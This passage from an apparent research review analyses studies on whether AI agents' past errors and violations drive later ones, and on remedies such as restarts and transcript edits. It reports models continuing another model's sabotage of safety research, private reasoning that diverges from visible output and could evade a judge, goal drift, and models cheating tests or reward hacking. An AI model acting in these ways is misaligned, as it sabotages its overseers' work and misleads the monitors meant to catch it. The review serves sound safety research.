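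Let A₁ be the accuracy at turn 1, and A₁₀₀(e) the accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The total loss has two parts:

A₁ − A₁₀₀(e) = [A₁ − A₁₀₀(0)] + [A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e)].

The first bracket is the loss from a long history without errors, and the second is the further loss from errors in that history. Sinha and colleagues found both. Larger models lost less accuracy as an error-free history grew longer, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making a model larger did not reduce this effect.

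Because the researchers chose the errors, differences between runs can't explain the result. It is good evidence that a history with many mistakes causes more mistakes in models that don't reason first. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single mistake, because the researchers varied the error rate over 99 turns. Many wrong answers in a history may also act as misleading examples of how to do the task. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

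Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because the software removed old reasoning from the transcript, so the model began reasoning afresh each turn. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Many agents can't ignore their history in this way, because they need to know what they have already done. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

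Gemma 3 12B also performed better when Sinha and colleagues let it see only its most recent turns, and the improvement grew as this sliding window shrank. A smaller window hides past mistakes but also shortens the transcript, so we can't tell from this test which change helped. The method also depends on the latest total containing everything the model needs from the past, which is a special feature of this task. An agent whose window dropped its rules could start to break them, as agents did in the experiment by Ying and colleagues.

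The evidence for more realistic tasks is only observational. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that agents did this in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on text-based household tasks. The repeated mistakes in each run could equally have had one lasting cause, such as a misunderstanding of the task.

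### One lasting error or many new ones

A run can contain many wrong answers because the model keeps carrying one mistake forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the small model Qwen3-8B had to number a record and add two integers, or flag a repeat if the record's code had appeared before. The model answered without reasoning, and its answers stayed in its history. Serval scored each part of the task separately.

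The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps when its history was left unchanged. Serval then raised one count by 10 in the model's own history in each of 20 runs. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in every run. The inserted error made the later lines wrong when compared with the true count, but it caused no new errors under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used, because each line correctly added one to the line before.

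The same ambiguity arises with violations. An agent that wrongly records a customer's consent may share that customer's data ten times because of one mistake. The ten violations would still be a true effect of the first error, but preventing them requires correcting one record rather than ten decisions. In a second arm of Serval's experiment, the software stated the true count before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

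Errors can also start for an outside reason and then sustain themselves. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, without inserting any errors, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, and on one of the two test machines 63% of its lines had the wrong count. The added text set off the miscounting, but the model's tendency to continue from its last number probably kept it going, so the added text alone can't account for all the later errors in such a log.

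Errors in recognising repeated codes followed a different pattern. The hazard of a first error was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% afterwards. To see whether earlier mistakes explained the rise, Serval counted only steps with an error-free history. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and it rose similarly on the second machine.

These are small numbers, but lasting differences between runs can't explain the rise, because such differences would have made the rate fall. The likelier cause is that the task got harder. The longest gaps between a code and its repeat could occur only late in a run, and the model mistook more new codes for old ones as codes accumulated. So self-conditioning is not the only reason errors become more common in long runs.

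### Copying past behavior

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise its portfolio's carbon emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, until the fund met a target. It then had to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks.

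Arike and colleagues first tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. Drift was much lower by nearly every measure, so distance was not the main cause.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents were copying their own past behavior. They kept the user's messages from the profit-seeking phase but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and it tended to be higher in the models that had drifted more in the original experiment. They conclude that pattern-matching is the main mechanism, but call these results only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

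A more basic limitation of the noise test is that it can't show that drifting leads to more drift, because the random strings contain no drift. Even in the original histories, the agent had been pursuing profit because its instructions told it to. The test does show that models imitate the form of their past messages, but an agent that copies meaningless replies can't use its trading tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score without pursuing profit.

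Other evidence that agents imitate themselves concerns task behavior rather than rules. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents in identical states imitated their earlier responses more when given a longer history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a tool call right after being shown that it failed. These tendencies could produce some of the runs of unusual tool calls in the Toolathlon logs.

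Arike and colleagues also swapped the histories of their most and least robust models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made purchases that conflicted with its goal, which it never did when continuing its own run. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they continued.

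### Robust models that inherit a drifting run

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same investment simulation to test newer models. Here the agent's goal was profit, and it was pressured through emails and news articles to care about the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, but seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift. Each newer model then continued the same 30-step run, in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for ten more steps.

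| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually moved further from the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Consistently returned to the goal |

The pressure continued throughout, but the newer models had resisted it in their own runs, so pressure alone doesn't explain the change. Something about the inherited run made several models drift. Reasoning reduced the drift but didn't fully prevent it, whereas it did in the running-total task.

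The experiment by Menon and colleagues can't show that the drift in the history was responsible, because the inherited and fresh runs it compared also differed in the length of the history, the model that wrote it and the stocks in the portfolio. It didn't include a control in which the inherited history was a 30-step run where GPT-4o mini kept to its goal.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because Menon and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds but started all ten continuations from the same drifting run. Comparing the seeds shows how much the results vary after the takeover, but not how much they would vary with a different history, which could be the larger source of uncertainty.

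The portfolio is another problem because it is part of the world state. When a fund is fully invested, the drift score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model inherits $80 million of the wrong stocks and $20 million of the right ones, which gives a score of 0.8. If it then invests another $100 million, all in the right stocks, but sells nothing, its score is still 0.4.

Something similar happened in another experiment, where the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps before switching to profit. When newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had run that phase and ten further steps, most put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including money already invested. That is a reasonable measure of whether the agent followed its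 instructions, but it doesn't show whether the transcript influenced the agent or the agent merely neglected to clean up the portfolio. To find out, an experimenter could pair the transcript from a drifting run with a clean portfolio, and a clean transcript with the portfolio from a drifting run.

In a second simulation, the agent ordered a queue of emergency-room patients. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it faced pressure to treat the sickest first, so drifting was arguably more ethical. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over a drifting run under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that this could be because the task was simpler, the run length was different or the models preferred one goal to the other. Another possible reason is that a queue is easier to repair than a portfolio, because the agent can reorder it.

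Menon and colleagues also had models continue their own histories. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. This shows that a model's own past can outweigh a new instruction. But pursuing profit had followed the instructions in force at the time, so the earlier steps were not violations.

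### Misconduct that another model began

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each model acted as a research agent doing safety research inside an AI company. In the first test, the agent started the task itself and had opportunities to sabotage it. The researchers found no sabotage by any model.

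In the second test, a separate model had already begun to sabotage the work. UK AISI generated these runs, cut them off at various points and had the Claude models continue them. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none.

The rise from 0% to 7% does not isolate the effect of one violation, because the inherited histories contained both the actions and reasoning that showed an intention to sabotage. The intention alone might have produced the later sabotage. Models in the second test also had a plan to follow, which models in the first test would have had to think of themselves.

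A clean comparison would also need histories in which the separate model does the same work honestly up to the same point, and histories in which it takes the same harmful action without any reasoning about sabotage. Even then, the result would apply to a model that continues misconduct another model began, which may behave differently from a model that began the misconduct itself.

The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. UK AISI found that all four could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. They rarely recognised that another model had written the history, so this is probably a smaller concern here. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, its private reasoning and its visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge that saw only the output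 could therefore undercount continued misconduct, and by more for some models than others.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found much higher rates in a test of 17 models on 100 short written scenarios. In each scenario, the model read that it had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam, and then chose its next action from two safe and two harmful options. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios.

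Rodríguez Salgado didn't test a harmless history with the neutral prompt, so the 76% rate isn't an estimate of the history's effect. The rate also depended on the layout of the choices, falling to 47% when the same actions appeared under different labels.

The experiment did include harmless histories under a second prompt, which told the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy. After three harmless actions, each model chose a harmful action in at most 8% of scenarios. One harmful earlier action raised the rate from 4% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and to 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one harmful action but reached 76% after two.

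These figures come from a controlled change to the history, and for some models a single act was enough to affect the choice. But the prompt instructed the model to continue whatever strategy the history showed, so the experiment partly measures obedience to that instruction. The models also made only one choice, without reasoning, and never saw any consequences. The figures are also somewhat unstable. With three harmful actions in the history and the consistency prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful action in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment and about 70% in a later one.

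### When the transcript and the world disagree

Editing an agent's history can have opposite effects depending on what has happened in its environment. Pakhomov and colleagues showed this for task errors in two experiments. The first used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills a grid by finding the correct value for each square. They saved 319 runs just after an agent had entered a wrong value, left the error in the grid and changed only the transcript. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs. The researchers measured how many of the next two or three unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

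| Change to the transcript | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None, apart from filler text | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Both the truthful note and the false record contained the correct value, but the note helped and the false record did harm. If the models had simply copied the correct value from the transcript, both edits should have helped.

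Part of the harm came from the model skipping a square that the record marked as finished, but more of the loss came from other squares, for reasons that Pakhomov and colleagues could not identify. Besides being true, the truthful note differed from the false record in that it came from the user, left the error visible and implied that work remained.

The second experiment, the AppWorld one described earlier, varied the reported result of a database change and the database itself. The table gives the share of tasks the models completed.

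| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Transcript reports success | 28% | 49% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points, while a true one raised it by 10. The interaction, which is the difference between these effects, was 27 points (97.5% confidence interval 14 to 42). Pakhomov and colleagues then tested six more models and found a clearly positive interaction in four, bringing the total to six of eight. A similar experiment on AgentCE-Bench found an interaction of only 4 points, so the size of the interaction depends heavily on the task.

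False reports of failure led agents to repeat actions. In tasks where the agent had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If a log wrongly recorded a forbidden action as failed, an agent might repeat it for the same reason, without having become more willing to break rules.

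Such mismatches also occur when no experimenter introduces them. Agents on AgentCE-Bench declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, and 393 of those runs still contained a wrong value whose entry had been confirmed in the transcript.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured how the influence of the transcript depends on the world. They did not measure the total effect of an error, because they had no arm without the error. In AppWorld, the database change was not a mistake. Most of the models continued histories written by another model, although GPT-5.5 continued its own in AppWorld.

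### The closest test of rule violations

The experiment by Tian and colleagues comes closest to addressing the question of repeated violations, because it changed one of the agent's own earlier actions and measured breaches of actual restrictions. In it, acting correctly on an item whose restriction had been lifted led to a later violation.

In all 13 open-weight models, violations were more frequent after such an item than after an ordinary one, but the size of the increase varied greatly. Qwen3.5-9B's violations rose from 1 in 192 runs to 45. Seed-OSS-36B's rose from none in 1,536 runs to 4, which could be chance.

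This comparison changes both what the agent reads and what it does. To isolate the effect of the action, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had correctly acted on the unrestricted item. They changed that action to skipping the item or asking the user, left everything else in place and restarted the agent at the restricted item. The agent then became more likely to skip the restricted item or ask about it. Changing the action to a skip at an ordinary item instead had about a fifth as much effect.

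The agents seem to have broken the rule unknowingly, because they misjudged the restricted item. When Tian and colleagues asked for a verdict before each action, most of the models called the restricted item allowed in the cases where they then acted on it. Writing each item's current status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. In a separate customer-service simulation, four models showed a similar pattern with reasoning turned on, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't always protect an agent from its history.

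The changed actions show more directly that the agent's own act matters. But each queue had only one restricted item, so no run could contain a second violation.

### How the studies compare

The table lists the features that most affect what each study can show about repeated violations.

| Study | Outcome | Author of the history | Comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong totals | Researchers' program | Same history without errors | 2025 |
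| Serval, changed count | Wrong counts | The model, with one number changed | Unchanged runs | 2025 |
| Arike and colleagues, noise test | Goal drift | Researchers' program | Original history, or one repeated token | 2024 |
| Menon and colleagues, takeover | Goal drift | GPT-4o mini | Fresh runs | 2025 |
| UK AISI, continuation | Sabotage | A separate model | Fresh runs | 2026 |
| Rodríguez Salgado | Harmful choices | The researcher | Safe history, only with the consistency prompt | 2024–2026 |
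| Pakhomov and colleagues | Task success | Mostly another model, with edits | Neutral note, or the opposite report | Mostly 2025–2026 |
| Tian and colleagues | Rule violations | The model, with one action changed | Unchanged action, or an ordinary item | Mostly 2026 |

Models that answered without reasoning showed the strongest effects on task errors, and newer and more capable models showed the low rates of continued sabotage. The studies also differ in task, outcome and control arm, so these results don't establish that newer models are generally less influenced by their histories. Comparisons within studies are also mixed. GPT-5.1 resisted drift better than most of the models that Menon and colleagues tested, but the most affected model in Tian and colleagues' experiment was among the newest. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, the consistency prompt affected the leading Claude and GPT-5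 models far more than their smaller versions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a model's own first violation on later ones, and neither does the reward-hacking experiment described earlier.

A small change to Tian and colleagues' design would provide the missing test. The experimenter would put two restricted items in each queue and select runs in which the agent broke the rule at the first item, then restart the agent many times at the second. Half of the restarts would keep the first violation in the agent's history, and the other half would replace it with a skip.

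## Choose a remedy that fits the cause

When an agent breaks a rule, its operator has to decide whether to let the run continue. A good prediction of further violations is enough for that decision, but preventing the next violation without stopping the run requires knowing why violations cluster.

### A first violation is a warning under either explanation

The Pólya urn and its matching mixture produce identical logs. In both, 100 of 1,000 runs violate at step one, and those runs then violate at 40% of later steps. Over the next ten steps, they commit an average of 400 violations, out of 1,000 across all runs. Stopping them ends a tenth of the runs and prevents 40% of the later violations, whatever the cause. This is worthwhile if the harm from the four violations each stopped run would have averaged outweighs the benefit of finishing its task.

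Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that an important class of policy decisions requires prediction rather than causal inference. Stopping a run is one of these decisions, because we know in advance that no more violations will occur in a stopped run.

Most other responses change how the run continues, and a prediction can't show what effect they will have. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on medical prediction models, explains that such a model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome assuming doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of what would happen if doctors changed the treatment because of its prediction. Similarly, 40% is the risk in a run that nobody interferes with.

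Intervening when a model predicts failure can lower an agent's success rate, even if the predictions are accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict task failure from an agent's steps. It rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several documents, these interventions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rate of another agent, Qwen-3-8B, fell from 57% to 51% in one test, and to 49% when the software intervened equally often at random. Most of the harm apparently came from the interruptions rather than from bad predictions.

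### What blocking one violation achieves

Suppose a filter catches the violation at step one and replaces it with a recorded compliant act. In the urn, a violation would have left 6 red balls among 15, a risk of 40% at step two. The average risk then stays at 40%, because further violations and compliant steps balance out:

0.4 × 11/20 + 0.6 × 6/20 = 0.40.

Ten later steps would therefore have contained 4.0 violations on average. After the recorded compliant act, the urn has 1 red ball among 15, so ten later steps contain 0.67 violations on average. The filter prevents the violation it blocks and about 3.3 later ones.

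In the mixture, the run was prone to violations from the start, and the filter doesn't change that. The run still commits an average of 4.0 violations in the next ten steps, so the filter prevents only the violation it blocks.

The benefit in the urn also depends on when the first violation occurs and what the filter records. If the first violation comes at step five, the four compliant steps before it have added 20 black balls, and blocking it prevents only about 1.4 violations over the following ten steps. If the filter deletes the step instead of recording compliance, the urn returns to its original 10% risk and the filter prevents 3.0 later violations. If the failed attempt stays in the transcript and influences the agent as much as a successful violation would, the filter prevents no later violations.

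A run may be prone to violations because of its prompt or because of an early misreading that happened by chance. The mixture doesn't distinguish these two causes, but restarting does. The table gives the average number of violations in the next ten steps for runs that violated at step one. Each new prompt is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, and every restart also resets the world state.

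| Response to the violation | Violations reinforce themselves | Prone by chance | Prone because of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Replace the violation with a compliant act | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Restart with the same prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Restart with a new prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Five remedies and three causes

The urn model doesn't separate a violation's effect through the transcript from its effect through the world state, but a real remedy may address only one of them.

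| Remedy | Run differences | Effect through the transcript | Effect through the world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt for future runs | Works if the prompt was at fault | Helps only by preventing first violations | Helps only by preventing first violations |
| Restart with the same prompt | Works if the bad start was chance | Works | Works if the world is reset too |
| Restart with a new prompt | Works if the start was chance or the new prompt is safer | Works | Works if the world is reset too |
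| Remove the violation from the transcript | No effect | Works | No effect, or harm |
| Repair the consequences | No effect on later violations | No effect on later violations | Works |

**Rewriting the prompt.** The clearest sign that a new prompt works is a lower hazard of a first violation in new runs, because no earlier violation can have influenced it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes close to measuring this, since it records whether a run cheats at all. Its coding tasks have tests that contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Under prompts that did little more than forbid changing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in over 85% of runs on the easier tasks. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain any flawed test, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

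On harder, multi-file tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand a flawed task to a person then cut it to 9%. That option addresses the obstacle itself, which would remain even if the transcript were cleaned up or the agent restarted.

An agent can follow a new instruction without committing fewer violations. Lee and colleagues added an instruction for three models to keep notes on the basis for each decision, and the share of runs with violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. But one of the three, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in all 48 of its runs and still committed violations in 54.2% of them, the same rate as without the notes.

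**Restarting.** Restarting with the same prompt works if the run went wrong by chance. To check whether it did, the operator can rerun prompts whose first run violated at step one and prompts whose first run complied at that step. In the numerical example, the reruns in both groups would violate at 10% of steps if the prompt made no difference, but at 40% and 6.7% respectively if the prompt accounted for all of the clustering. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an extreme case, a research task on which o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run, so restarting would have repeated the problem.

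Timing also limits how useful restarts are. In the Toolathlon logs, Lee found no clear difference in tool choice between successful and failed runs during the first half, so a monitor that checked only early steps would have had little basis for triggering a restart. Lee estimated a gain from restarting later, but that estimate is untested.

To learn whether a new prompt adds anything, the operator should compare it with a restart under the old one. Otherwise the operator may mistake a lucky second attempt for an effect of the new prompt. But restarts discard good work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, reset failed attempts at computer tasks and gave the agent lessons from them. On one benchmark, task success was 70.8% with these resets and 78.7% when the agent continued instead. In one run on another benchmark, the agent restarted 26 times, discarding its completed repairs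 each time, and never met all the requirements.

**Removing the violation from the transcript.** This works if seeing its own violation makes the agent likelier to commit another. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the equivalent for task errors. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with a clean transcript, and p₁ the lower chance when earlier errors are visible. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

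1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

if the software clears the transcript before each attempt, and

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

if it doesn't. With the paper's values for a coding benchmark, p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, three attempts give 98.6% and 81.2%. But the model assumes that every clean attempt has the same chance of success. Tasks that an agent has already failed are harder on average, so its next attempt will succeed less often even with a clean transcript. An analyst who estimates p₁ from ordinary retries would mistake some of that difficulty for an effect of the visible errors.

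There is also an argument for leaving errors in view. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners keep failed actions in the transcript so that the model can use the evidence and stop repeating them. Zhuang and colleagues' system is designed to keep the evidence without the full record. It lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring both the transcript and the files, and adds a note about what went wrong. They tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, with and without each part of the system.

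| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent continued | 62% |
| Transcript and files, with a note | 88% |
| Transcript and files, without a note | 51% |
| Files only, with a note | 66% |
| Transcript only, with a note | 44% |

Restoring only the transcript was worse than restoring nothing, which agrees with the transcript-cleaning results of Pakhomov and colleagues. The agents chose when to go back and how far, so the table compares whole policies, not the effect of one edit. Zhuang and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using 50 identical copies of failed runs. The full system completed 30% of them, and continuing completed 8%. All these outcomes measure task success, so a test for violations would have to restore runs just after a violation, edit only the transcript in half of them and compare the later violation rates.

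**Repairing the consequences** of a violation works only if those consequences are what keeps the violations going. In the earlier invented example, revoking the agent's administrator rights lowers the rate of later violations from 26% to 16%. The corresponding test should reverse the consequences, leave the record of the violation in place, and check that the repair lasts.

Telling the agent about the problem is unlikely to be enough. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models from 129 points just after an agent had made an error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Most of these were task errors. The models corrected 2% of the errors without help, 2% when the software told them that an error existed or where it was, and 11% when given a repair plan. Task success was a poor guide to whether the error had been repaired. In one of the three environments,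 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place.

Having a program or a person make the repair is safer, but the agent may reverse it. When Dokme and colleagues had their software correct the error, the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. For 15 of the 129 errors, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could fix the damage, so only blocking the act beforehand would have helped.

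### How the wrong remedy can look right

Suppose the prompt causes the violations, and the operator cleans the transcripts of the 100 runs that violated at step one. Those runs still commit 400 violations in the next ten steps. Their violation rate drops from 100% at step one to 40% at step two, which may lead the operator to think the cleaning worked. The rate would have dropped just as far without the cleaning, because she chose only runs that violated at step one. If the cause is an instruction to persist, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, that instruction is still in the transcript after the cleaning.

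The opposite mistake is to screen prompts when each violation makes more violations likely. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 prompts once each for eleven steps and drops the 100 whose runs violated at step one. The dropped prompts' runs contain an average of five violations, compared with 0.67 in the others, so the dropped prompts seem riskier. But if violations reinforce themselves as in the urn, every prompt starts a new run with the same 10% risk. Another 1,000 runs with the remaining prompts would contain 1,100 violations on average, as many as before. If the prompts had differed as in the mixture, the total would have fallen to 733.

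### Test the remedy when the cause is uncertain

An operator who can't tell how much of the repeat gap is a true effect can randomise the remedy. After the first violation in each sandboxed run, the software randomly assigns the run to continue, have the violation replaced, restart with the same prompt or restart with a new one. The operator then counts each group's violations over the next ten opportunities, along with its completed tasks and cost. If replacing the violation reduces later violations, the original violation was having an effect of its own, but if only the new prompt reduces them, the old prompt was probably the cause.

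Such a test can be small if the effect is large. In the numerical example, the violation count over ten steps has a standard deviation of about 2.8 in runs that continue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4 violations to 3 at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 120 independent runs per group. A fall from 4.0 to 0.7 would be clear with about ten runs per group.

The comparison must include runs that would have gone well anyway, if the remedy will reach them too. Vasudev and colleagues divide the effect of an intervention into recoveries and disruptions. If p is the failure rate without it, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures, the success rate changes by

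pr − (1 − p)d.

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). The same formula applies to violations if "failure" means a run that violates again.

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gave a gain of 4.7 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the interventions raised success from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

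The disruption rate of 56% includes some failures that the intervention didn't cause. An agent that attempts the same task twice with no intervention will sometimes succeed once and fail once, and the calculation counts these chance changes as recoveries and disruptions. They cancel out in the overall change, so a useless remedy shows no gain on average. But r and d depend on how variable the agent is, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against carrying them over from one kind of task to another. The operator should repeat the pilot when the model or the tasks change.
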